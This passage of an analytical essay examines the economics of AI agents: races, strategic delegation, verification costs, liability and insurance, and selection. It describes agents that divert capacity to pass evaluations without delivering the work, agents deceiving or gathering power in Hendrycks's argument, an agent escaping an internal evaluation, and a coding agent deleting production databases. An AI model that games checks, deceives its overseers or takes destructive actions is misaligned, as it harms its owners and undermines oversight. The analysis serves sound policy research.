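The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, an improvement in detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium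 in which both stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it.

A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety knowledge. If the annual risk from racing is constant, the firms do better by racing when that risk is 3 percent and by keeping pace when it is 6 percent.

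Even so, firms may continue to race. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, so two firms that would gain from restraint can remain stuck in a race. Racing stops being an equilibrium only at higher levels of risk. Because the firms count only their own lost profits, they may keep racing even when the risk is far too large for everyone else.

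Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their newest systems until they release them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices, and makes it harder to keep both to a safe pace. This is compatible with the 2013 result that knowledge is dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. A leader that learns a rival is close behind is tempted to cut precautions, whereas a firm that sees its rival slow down can more safely slow down too. Inspectors could provide only the second kind of knowledge if they could confirm that a laboratory had paused without revealing how advanced its systems are.

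### Agents chosen to frighten rivals

Competition can also reward a firm for using an agent with a goal that differs from its own, even without a race or any risk of disaster. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers analysed it in the 1980s, as did Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of $100 minus $1 for each unit they sell in total, and each unit costs $10 to make. Each owner lets an agent decide how much to sell. An agent that seeks only profit sells (90 − *r*)/2 units when its rival sells *r*. If both agents do this, each sells 30 units, the price is $40, and each owner earns $900.

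Now suppose only the first owner can commit her agent to sell a fixed amount whatever happens. Her most profitable choice is 45 units. The second firm's agent sees this and cuts its sales to 22.5 units, because selling more would push the price down too far. At a price of $32.50, the first owner earns $1,012.50 and the second earns $506.25.

She can get the same result by changing what her agent wants. An agent that values each unit sold at $22.50 more than the profit it brings will sell 45 units. This agent serves her interests less faithfully because it will give up some profit to sell more, and that is why the rival sells less.

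The second owner can do the same. If each owner makes the best choice given the other's, both have their agents count an extra $18 of value for every unit sold, and each agent sells 36 units. The price falls to $28, and each owner earns $648. Both would earn more if neither had started, but an owner who alone went back to an agent that seeks only profit would earn just $576.

The agents' overselling is a residual loss in the sense of the first section. With her rival selling 36 units, an owner deciding for herself would sell 27 and earn $729, which is $81 more than she earns with her agent. She accepts this loss because a profit-seeking agent would not have led the rival to sell less.

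The strategy also gives her a reason not to supervise. If she can overrule her agent, she will be tempted to cut its sales to 27 units, and a rival that expects this will sell more. To keep the advantage, she has to show that she cannot or will not step in. Human oversight would normally reduce her agency costs, but here it takes away what she gained by delegating.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than it can influence a human manager's. They discuss this mainly for bargaining, where a principal often does better with an agent who is less desperate to reach a deal. If both sides send such agents, they may miss a deal that would have benefited both, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom".

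The argument holds only if the rival can see the agent's goal and believes that the owner will not change it. A secret goal of increasing sales would only make the agent oversell. An owner who can retrain her AI agent overnight may struggle to convince rivals that it will stay aggressive.

The result also depends on how firms compete. If they sell somewhat different products and set prices instead of quantities, an owner usually gains from an agent that charges more than a profit-seeker would, because the rival then raises its price too. Both owners can earn more at their customers' expense. In the example where firms set quantities, part of what the owners lost went to their customers, because the price fell from $40 to $28.

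AI agents might also end this damaging rivalry by cooperating. Hadfield and Koh describe work on programs that read each other's source code before they act, which can make cooperation stable even in a single encounter. In the example, each agent could sell only 22.5 units after confirming that the other would do the same. Each owner would then earn $1,012.50, but customers would pay $55 per unit.

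Strategic delegation explains why a firm might choose an agent whose goal differs from its own, but not why competition would favour goals that nobody chose. An agent that hoards computing time or hides its mistakes would not make any rival produce less, so its owner would bear the loss and gain nothing.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

A firm may also check less because checking stays expensive while the work gets cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases its account on this difference. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is *wt*/*S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time before a mistake comes to light, and *S* is the expert's experience. That time is seconds for a programmer checking whether code runs, but may be years for an investor waiting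 to learn whether a strategy was sound. Whoever vouches for the strategy is responsible for it throughout that time, even if reading it took an hour.

Firms automate a task when an agent does it for less than a person's wage. They can afford to verify the agent's work when doing so costs less than their verification budget, the most they are willing to pay for safety. Tasks that are worth automating but too expensive to verify properly fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone.

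Suppose agents are cheaper than people at 30 percent of tasks, and firms can afford to verify 40 percent of tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Then 12 percent of all tasks are automated and affordable to verify, and 18 percent are automated but too expensive to verify. If effective computing power doubles, agents become cheaper at 60 percent of tasks, and those shares rise to 24 and 36 percent. The amount of unchecked automated work doubles even though no firm has become more careless.

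Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become harder. People learn to judge work by doing it, so when agents take over junior staff's routine tasks, fewer people become experts. In the simplest version of the model, if this practice falls by half and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. Developers can also use experts' corrections and reviews as training data, so experts' checking helps to automate more of their own work.

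Firms can lower the cost of verification by using AI to check AI, but the checker may share the agent's blind spots, so the firm's records can show steady quality while the true quality falls. The paper discusses other remedies that might work better, such as simulated practice for junior staff and tools that make an agent's behaviour easier for experts to read. It also notes that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check is therefore likely to vary a great deal between kinds of work.

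How much a firm checks also depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose an AI agent drafts contracts, and one draft in 20 contains an error that does $2,000 of damage. Each draft causes $100 of damage on average, and a lawyer can catch every error for $40 a draft. A firm that bears all the damage will have every draft checked, but one that bears only a third saves about $33 per check, so it will have none checked. If some drafts are riskier than others, a firm will check only those where its share of the expected damage exceeds $40, so it will check fewer as its share falls. A firm with almost no liability does only the checking that the law or its customers require. Catalini and colleagues also conclude that where the private penalty for failure is low, the verification budget collapses and firms deploy agents without expert oversight.

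This argument applies even without competition, because a monopoly with no liability would have no more reason to pay the lawyer than a competitive firm would. Competition adds pressure on the firms that do check, because a rival that skips the lawyer can charge less. Catalini and colleagues expect this pressure to push firms towards unverified work, but their core model takes the verification budget as given rather than deriving it from competition, and they only sketch the extensions that discuss how firms set it. Their paper is therefore stronger evidence that checking will become scarce than that competition will make it scarcer.

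They also suggest that competition might do the opposite, because as ordinary output becomes cheap, customers may pay more for output they can trust, and verification could become a firm's "most defensible" technology. In the contract example, clients bear the other two thirds of the damage, about $67 a draft. A careful firm spends $40 on the lawyer but saves its own $33 share of the damage, so a checked draft costs it only $7 more. Clients who can tell that a lawyer has checked the draft will pay the extra $7, and the careless firm will lose their business. If they can't tell, the careless firm can promise the same check and charge less.

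Firms might keep records that nobody can alter, or insure clients against errors, to prove that they did the checking. Catalini and colleagues expect clients to pay a premium for this proof. They also suspect that the best experts will gather in a few firms rich enough to guarantee results, leaving the rest of the market with cheap automation and no guarantee. A client who wanted a checked contract would then have only those few firms to choose from.

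## Whether a firm pays for its own agents' failures

As with the AI-drafted contracts, a firm has less reason to monitor its agents when other people bear part of the damage. If monitoring also delays its product, monitoring is worthwhile only if the firm bears a larger share of the damage.

In an invented example, a firm's output is worth 100. Monitoring its agents costs 10 and cuts the losses they cause from 25 to 5. If the firm bears all of these losses, it nets 85 with monitoring and 75 without. If it bears only 40 percent, it nets 88 with monitoring and 90 without, so a rival that does not monitor can undercut it. Because monitoring costs 10 and prevents losses of 20, it pays only if the firm bears at least half of the losses.

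Monitoring may also delay the firm's product and lose it customers. If those lost customers cost the firm another 6, monitoring pays only if the firm bears at least 80 percent of the losses from its agents' failures. If they cost it 12, monitoring and delay together cost 22 and prevent losses of only 20, so monitoring does not pay even for a firm that bears every loss.

| Share of losses the firm bears | No monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring, delay costs 6 | Monitoring, delay costs 12 |
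|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 85 | 79 | 73 |
| 80% | 80 | 86 | 80 | 74 |
| 50% | 87.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| 40% | 90 | 88 | 82 | 76 |

Full liability therefore solves the problem of external losses but not the problem of delay. Much of the 12 that the firm loses through delay goes to whichever rival serves its customers, so the two firms and the public together may still gain from monitoring. A court could make monitoring profitable for the firm by charging it more than 110 percent of the damage. If a rule instead required all the competing firms to monitor, none would fall behind, so the delay would cost each of them much less than 12.

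Catalini and colleagues find that checking collapses where the private penalty is low, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Tsoy's travel agencies pay for their chatbots' accidents and lose no time to safety training, so they are closer to the top row without delay.

### When one firm's losses change other firms' agents

The example treats the agents' behaviour as fixed. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, lets that behaviour depend on wages and on what agents at other firms do.

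In Pinter's model, each firm owns computing capacity, *A*, and hands it to an AI agent. The agent puts part of it into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task that the owner did not authorise. In his running example, a software firm's agent uses capacity to pass performance evaluations without delivering the software that the firm wanted. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot enforce a particular use of the capacity. After the agent has divided the capacity, the owner hires workers, who produce more when the agent has done more useful work.

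After production, a common loss may destroy part of every firm's output. Its probability is 1 − exp(−*ξX*), where *X* is the total capacity that all agents divert and *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. An agent's unauthorised actions may damage other firms directly, or a failure at one firm may spread through shared systems. Pinter gives the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as an example of agents harming a firm other than their own.

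The agent values its firm's profit and also its score on the unauthorised task. It chooses *b* to maximise

*m*Π(*A* − *b*) + *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit before any common loss, and *m* is the fraction of it the firm can expect to keep after allowing for the loss. The agent puts weight *ψ* on its score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly the gain in score from further diversion shrinks. The agent diverts capacity until the gain in score from one more unit, *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*), equals the resulting fall in expected profit.

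If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI work for people to build on, and they want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until everybody has a job again. The lower wage makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that cares about profit a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline.

With the values he uses for illustration, his formulas also imply that most of the restraint would exist even if wages did not change. If one firm's agent halves its useful work and the wage stays the same, another unit of useful work becomes 59 percent more valuable to that firm because it is scarcer there. If every agent halves its useful work, the wage falls by 13 percent and the value of another unit rises by 74 percent.

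Price discipline also differs from the mechanisms behind the discipline claim. All the firms in Pinter's model are alike, and none takes business from a rival whose agents are worse, so the model is not evidence for or against the idea that badly controlled firms lose customers.

The common loss counteracts price discipline. When agents divert more, the loss becomes more likely and firms expect to keep less of their profit. The agent's score does not fall, because a coding agent has passed its test whether or not a disaster later wipes out the firm's income. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive relative to diversion, so each agent diverts more, which raises the risk further. No agent has a reason to hold back for the others' sake, because each is too small to affect the risk.

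Pinter gives a numerical example in which this feedback produces three equilibria, outcomes in which the agents divert exactly as much as they expected one another to. Each firm has one unit of capacity, and a common loss destroys 99 percent of output. In the three equilibria, agents divert about 0.03, 0.35 and 0.87 of the capacity. The other figures in this table follow from his formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Profit that firms expect to keep | Value of a further unit of useful work, before the loss | Output before the loss, compared with no diversion |
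|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14% | 86% | 0.20 | 99% |
| 0.35 | 83% | 18% | 0.28 | 92% |
| 0.87 | 99% | 2% | 1.05 | 66% |

At the highest level of diversion, useful work is so scarce that another unit is worth five times as much as at the lowest level. But firms expect to keep only about 2 percent of what that unit earns, so the agents continue to pursue their scores. The three rows have the same firms and agents and differ only in what the agents expect.

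If agents start by expecting diversion a little below 0.35 and repeatedly revise their expectations to match the diversion that results, they end up at 0.03, but if they start a little above 0.35, they end up at 0.87. Pinter cautions that this procedure does not describe how a real economy would adjust. The low-diversion outcome is also fragile because it disappears if *ψ* rises from 0.023 to just above 0.027, an increase of less than a fifth.

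Owners also decide how much capacity to install. Each owner allows for diversion by her own agent but takes wages and the common risk as given. In the version with one industry, Pinter finds that owners install too much if agents divert some capacity and the feedback through risk is not too strong. In his illustration, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people as a whole. Firms can therefore delegate too much even without a race, because each ignores its own contribution to the common risk.

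This result can reverse when there are two industries. If firms that make devices install more AI capacity, software becomes scarcer and its price rises, which may draw the software firms' agents back to useful work. In one of Pinter's examples, a small expansion of one industry's capacity lowers total diversion and makes people better off.

### Verification and common control

In the basic model, owners can do nothing about diversion once they have delegated. Pinter then lets them pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that does not do what the firm needs. Verification reduces the weight *ψ* that the agent puts on its score, and each further reduction costs the owner more than the last.

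More verification lowers diversion, but by less than each owner expects. When all firms verify more, useful output grows, firms compete for the same workers and the wage rises. This makes useful AI work less profitable, which pushes the agents back towards diversion. Without common risk, owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. With common risk, verification at one firm also protects the others, and owners ignore that benefit too. Whether they buy too much or too little depends on which effect is larger.

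Pinter gets a clearer result for shifting money from capacity to verification. If all firms move a little of their spending this way, starting from the amounts their owners chose, each has less capacity but controls it better. Useful output at first stays about the same, while the agents divert less. As the common risk falls, the agents do more useful work, and people benefit from both the lower risk and the extra work. The result holds only if diversion adds to the common risk and, again, the feedback is not too strong. It supports more checking per unit of delegated work, not more checking by firms that keep expanding. It also does not show that a subsidy for verification would help, since firms might respond by changing their capacity in some other way.

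Pinter also considers what happens when one controller, perhaps an outside provider, directs the agents of many firms together. The controller is large enough to affect wages and the common risk, and it takes both effects into account. Diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which gives it more reason to divert, but also endangers the profits of all its clients, which gives it less. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore raise or lower diversion. Near the low-diversion outcome in the table, the danger to clients matters far more than the saving on wages, so common control lowers diversion.

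Two firms' agents do not have a common controller in this sense just because the firms rent the same model. The agents may have the same faults, but they do not choose their actions jointly unless something coordinates them.

### Where the numbers come from

Pinter chose the values behind the three equilibria, and they describe an extremely dangerous economy. If agents diverted a tenth of all capacity, the chance of a common loss would be 39 percent, and that loss would leave people with 1 percent of their output.

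To find more plausible values, Pinter asked four language models to assess 10,000 hypothetical software firms over one year, and collected three responses from each model. The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert without a common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted a tenth of capacity, and how much income would survive it. Their central estimates were a 0.5 to 2.5 percent chance of a common loss, with 80 to 90 percent of income surviving.

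Each of the twelve sets of central answers leads to a single equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1 and 6.6 percent of capacity. The common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The low diversion is weak reassurance, because most of the responses stated it directly and the calculation returned it almost unchanged. As Pinter acknowledges, the model adds only the finding that common risk makes little difference at these values.

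These estimates are not measurements either, because a language model's estimate of how AI agents behave in 10,000 imaginary firms reflects what people have written on the subject. The twelve responses came from four models, so they are not twelve independent observations, and Pinter could not verify the models' exact versions. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent. Pinter could again produce three equilibria by combining values from within the range one response gave, although no model had proposed that combination.

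The assumption that the agent cares about profit matters even more. Pinter suggests that it might, because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing time. But an agent trained to complete tasks may not care about profit, and then a higher return on useful work would give it no reason to divert less. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything.

The mildest cases are sensitive to this assumption too. In one response from Anthropic's Claude model, agents divert 2 percent of capacity. Pinter's formulas imply that they would divert about 37 percent if they put half as much weight on profit and everything else stayed the same. The jump is this large because, at the values used for the survey, the score keeps rising almost in proportion to diversion. The jump would be smaller if the score levelled off sooner.

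The same response also changes the result for common control, because the common loss is now unlikely and mild, and the saving on wages matters more than the danger to clients. Under the formulas, ten controllers, each directing a tenth of all firms, would divert about 5 percent of capacity. Four would divert 10 percent, and a single one about 45 percent. The last figure holds only if the controller can push down wages across the whole economy and counts the saving as a success. A provider whose clients hire only a small part of the workforce could not push down wages this way.

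Pinter's model is therefore best read as a description of how two forces interact, and it does not yet measure the size of either. He proposes estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents divert and how they respond to prices and firms' reward rules. Firms in the model cannot switch between AI providers, so it leaves out competition between agents for work, which might discipline them most directly.

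### How much liability returns to the firm

The law largely determines how much of a loss falls on the firm that could have prevented it. The broadest change is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which from 9 December 2026 covers software and AI systems, including those that firms supply as online services. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), injured people must prove that a defect in the product caused their damage, but not that anybody was careless. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and removes the old financial caps on liability, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains.

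Outsiders can rarely see why an AI agent failed, so access to evidence matters as much as the liability rule. Courts can order a firm to disclose what it knows about its product. German courts can also order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A firm therefore gains little by keeping poor records of what its agents did.

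Much of the damage from AI agents nevertheless falls outside the directive. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a company gets no compensation if a rented agent deletes its database. The directive also does not cover money that a customer loses through an agent's decisions. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, illustrates this gap with the bank JPMorgan, which leaves its AI agent's losses with the client. The firm that sold the agent under its own brand would be liable for an injury the agent caused, even if the firm was not at fault, but a client who lost money on a bad investment the agent made would have to rely on the contract or another law.

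The directive also makes the wrong party pay if the aim is to encourage firms that use agents to monitor them. Liability falls on those who make, brand, import, distribute or substantially modify a product. A firm that uses somebody else's agent to run a warehouse is not liable under the directive merely for using it, although the firm may be the only party able to watch what the agent does there. Its reason to monitor must come from ordinary negligence law, its contracts or its own losses.

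Liability also has a gap for faults that nobody could have found. In most EU member states, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect. Finland excludes this defence and Germany keeps it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A firm excused from paying for such faults still has as much reason to run existing tests, but it has less reason to invent better ones. This is a serious weakness in the case of AI agents, because their worst faults may be ones that no current test can reveal.

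Responsibility for harm during testing is even harder to assign. The directive applies to products that a firm has placed on the market or put into service, and an agent that breaks out of an internal evaluation may be neither. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses this problem with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, along with other gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. In October 2026, lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

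The directive takes effect through national laws, and several countries were late. Reed Smith counted only three countries that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany followed in October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not published a draft five days before the deadline. In Britain, the Law Commission has also proposed treating software and AI as products, but it does not expect to report until late 2027.

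In the United States, most comparable rules are still proposals. In September 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, arguing that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat put forward a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

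A longer draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would have avoided several of the gaps in the European rules. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would have allowed claims for financial harm as well as injury. If a developer and a firm using its system had both contributed to the damage, the victim could have recovered the full amount from either. Contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would have had no effect, so a provider could not simply have passed its losses to the client.

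### Harms larger than the firm

Even under perfect liability law, a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose monitoring costs $2 million a year and removes a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 billion disaster. It prevents an average loss of $10 million a year, so it is well worth its cost. But it saves a firm with $50 million in assets an average of only $500,000 a year, because the firm would bear just 5 percent of the loss. The firm would have to bear 20 percent for monitoring to save it as much as it spends.

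Competition can make this worse by lowering a firm's profits, which leaves it with fewer assets to lose in a disaster.

The largest AI developers have much more to lose than the firm in the example, but their agents could also do more damage. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in large estimates because they sell the cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the Hindustan Times' republication of the Journal's report, adds that a major incident could overwhelm a company's financial reserves.

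### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance could make up for a firm's lack of assets. If an insurer covered the whole $1 billion disaster and could see whether the firm monitored its agents, it would charge the firm about $10 million a year more for not monitoring them. The firm would then choose to spend $2 million on monitoring. If the insurer could not see whether the firm monitored, it would have to charge the same premium either way, so monitoring would not reduce the firm's premium.

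Insurers of AI risks often run simulations before setting a price, to test how likely a system is to make errors, according to Hindustan Times. This makes the better outcome possible, but the available cover is small. The reinsurer Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million. In the example, such a policy would double the amount at stake from $50 million to $100 million. At a fair premium, monitoring would then save the firm $1 million a year, only half the cost of monitoring. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it.

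Some people in the industry want the US government to guarantee these liabilities. The guarantee would pay victims, but it would also weaken developers' reason to be careful unless the government charged careless developers more for it.

Ordinary business insurance may stop covering claims that involve AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage or advertising claims arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes wording that extends it to any use of AI "by any person or entity".

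It is uncertain how many insurers will use these exclusions. Insurance Journal interviewed a lawyer and a co-author of the standard wording for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), and neither knew in July how widely insurers would adopt them. The insurer AIG told a state regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had sought permission to use, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. An insurer that excludes AI may also lose clients to a competitor that covers it. The broker Marsh has said that it will recommend its clients look elsewhere if their insurer excludes AI. Many AI losses still fall under existing policies, as Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) points out.

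An insurance exclusion for AI may strengthen a firm's reason to monitor its agents if the firm can afford its losses. Suppose the firm in the first example is liable for everything its agents do, but its insurer pays 60 percent of the losses and charges the same premium whether or not the firm monitors. The firm bears only 40 percent of the losses and does better without monitoring. If the insurer then excludes AI, the firm bears all of the losses and does better with monitoring. If a firm cannot afford its losses, the exclusion mainly leaves victims without compensation.

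Agents raise a further difficulty because they can do damage without breaking in. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production databases and backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber insurance usually assumes an intruder, whereas this agent had valid credentials. Some policies expressly cover AI, but a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

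Insurers most fear losses that strike many clients at once. An executive at the broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. Some insurers therefore exclude failures that hit many customers together. Such failures resemble the common loss in Pinter's model, so insurance is least available where each firm already has the least reason to be careful.

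Insurers might also punish careless executives directly. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. Directors would then have a personal reason to deal with reported problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them.

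### What audit rules add

Audits can help insurers and clients make a firm bear the losses from its agents' failures, though audits do not transfer those losses themselves. An insurer can use an audit to set a firm's premium, and a client can use one to choose a supplier. Compulsory audits can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of delay, which liability leaves in place, because a developer that waits for an evaluator falls less far behind if its rivals must wait too.

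California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers of the most powerful models must report serious safety incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The large developers subject to this penalty have annual revenue of more than $500 million, so one violation costs them less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty is for failing to publish or report, not for damage from an incident, and the act gives private parties no right to sue over those failures.

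The Frontier Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would require independent evaluation of advanced AI developers, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). The AI developer Anthropic has circulated its own draft proposal, under which registered evaluators would regularly review each large developer and its models. The evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so whether it increased such evaluation overall would depend on the laws it replaced.

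Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term threat of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An ordinary fault that cost each of 1,000 client firms $500,000 would total $500 million, which is below the threshold, and the firms would have to recover the money from the developer through their contracts or bear the loss themselves.

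## Whether selection favours good control or little human control

Courts make a firm pay for damage only after it has happened. Competition also responds late, because it selects firms on their measured results over a limited period. Customers, investors and rivals can see what a firm earned over the past few years, but not the disasters it risked and avoided by luck.

### Growth before ruin

As in the earlier example of rare disasters, a firm that skips monitoring and runs a 2 percent chance of ruin each year has about an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of lasting ten years. During that time, it can use the savings to cut prices or open new branches, and outgrow rivals that monitor carefully.

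Suppose a group of careful firms and a group of careless firms start at the same size, and the careful firms grow by 10 percent a year. The outcome after ten years depends on how fast the careless firms grow before a disaster.

| Yearly growth of a careless firm | Size of a surviving careless firm (careful firm = 100) | Size of the whole careless group (careful group = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 109 | 89 |
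| 12.2% | 122 | 100 |
| 15% | 156 | 127 |

At 15 percent, selection favours careless firms. Those that survive grow enough to more than make up for those that are ruined, and careless firms end up with 56 percent of the industry.

At 11 percent, the careless group loses ground, so without imitation a policy of skipping monitoring would eventually die out. Yet after ten years, 82 percent of the careless firms are still in business and larger than the careful ones. An executive who copies the most successful firms will therefore copy careless ones, which can spread the policy. An investor who backs firms on their ten-year record will make the same mistake.

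These figures assume that disasters strike firms separately. If all the careless firms instead rented the same model, one hidden fault could ruin them all on the same day. There would then be an 82 percent chance of ten years without a failure, and it would take about 34 years for a disaster to become more likely than not. By then, careless firms growing at 15 percent would make up more than four fifths of the industry. Selection would therefore favour the careful firms only after a disaster had destroyed most of the industry.

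### Hendrycks's argument

Selection may also act on the AI agents themselves. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it would favour agents that people do not control. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems will differ from one another, new ones will derive from old ones, and some will spread faster than others.
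2. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will adopt the agents that give them an advantage. These agents will take over human roles.
3. The agents that spread most will tend to be selfish, because an agent that deceives others and gathers power will outlast one that gives way to human interests.
4. If such agents become more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

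Few critics dispute that evolution can happen outside biology. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) also says that evolution requires neither DNA nor cells. The claim about companies and armed forces applies the race claim to human oversight: an agent that waits for approval acts more slowly than one that does not.

The third step is harder to defend. A company gains from an agent that works without supervision, but not from one that deceives the company. Selfish agents would spread through competition only if buyers could not recognise them, or if the harm fell on somebody else.

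*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and complained that his paper offered only verbal arguments. The post asked why nobody had applied the many formal models in evolutionary biology and economics to AI.

### Ely and Szentes's model

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether a competitive market can stop the spread of machines that favour machines. Hendrycks assumes that AI competes with people, but the machines in their model only help people produce things. Their stated conclusions have not changed since the first draft. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) printed the paper's abstract in October, and the University of Oxford's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture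 2025* (2025) used the same abstract to announce a talk by Ely.

The model has hardware, electricity and a consumption good. Each firm runs one machine, which wears out after one round of production. People decide how much electricity the machine gets, but its software determines what the machine makes. The software first makes *h* new machines and then turns any remaining output into consumption goods. Every new machine carries a copy of the software that made it.

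In an invented example, *H* machines that share *E* units of electricity produce 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*) units of output, and the economy has 100 units of electricity. People are best off with 100 machines, which produce 200 units. Of these, 100 replace worn-out machines and 100 go to consumers. Each machine beyond 100 adds less output than it takes to replace it. With 300 machines, the economy produces 300 units, and all of them go to replacing machines.

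In the efficient economy, *h* is 1. Machines, electricity and consumption goods can all sell for $1 a unit. A firm then pays $1 for its machine and $1 for electricity, sells one new machine and one consumption good, and breaks even.

If a copying error produces a few machines with *h* = 1.1, each makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 consumption goods. A firm with such a machine still earns $2 and breaks even, so its accounts show no problem and no rival can undercut it. But these machines, which Ely and Szentes call mutants, multiply by 1.1 in every round, while ordinary machines only replace themselves. After about 24 rounds there are ten times as many mutants as at the start.

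The outcome depends on how well buyers can tell the machines apart. If AI is perfectly transparent, every type of machine can have its own price. Suppose the mutant's copies sell for nothing. A firm that runs a mutant then receives only $0.90 for its consumption goods and pays $1 for electricity, so it switches the mutant off, and the efficient economy is stable.

Transparency makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. Ely and Szentes also find an equilibrium in which all machines sell for $1 even though everybody can identify the mutants. Firms have no reason to switch the mutants off at that price, so the mutants spread. Buyers keep self-promoting machines in check by refusing to pay for them, and they must refuse even though they would lose nothing by buying one at the going price.

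If nobody can tell the machines apart, they all sell at the same price and receive the same electricity, and the efficient economy is unstable. Only one stable equilibrium remains. In the example, it has 300 machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough to make one copy of itself and leaves nothing for consumers. No mutant can multiply faster because it has no spare output to divert, and any machine programmed to make fewer copies dies out.

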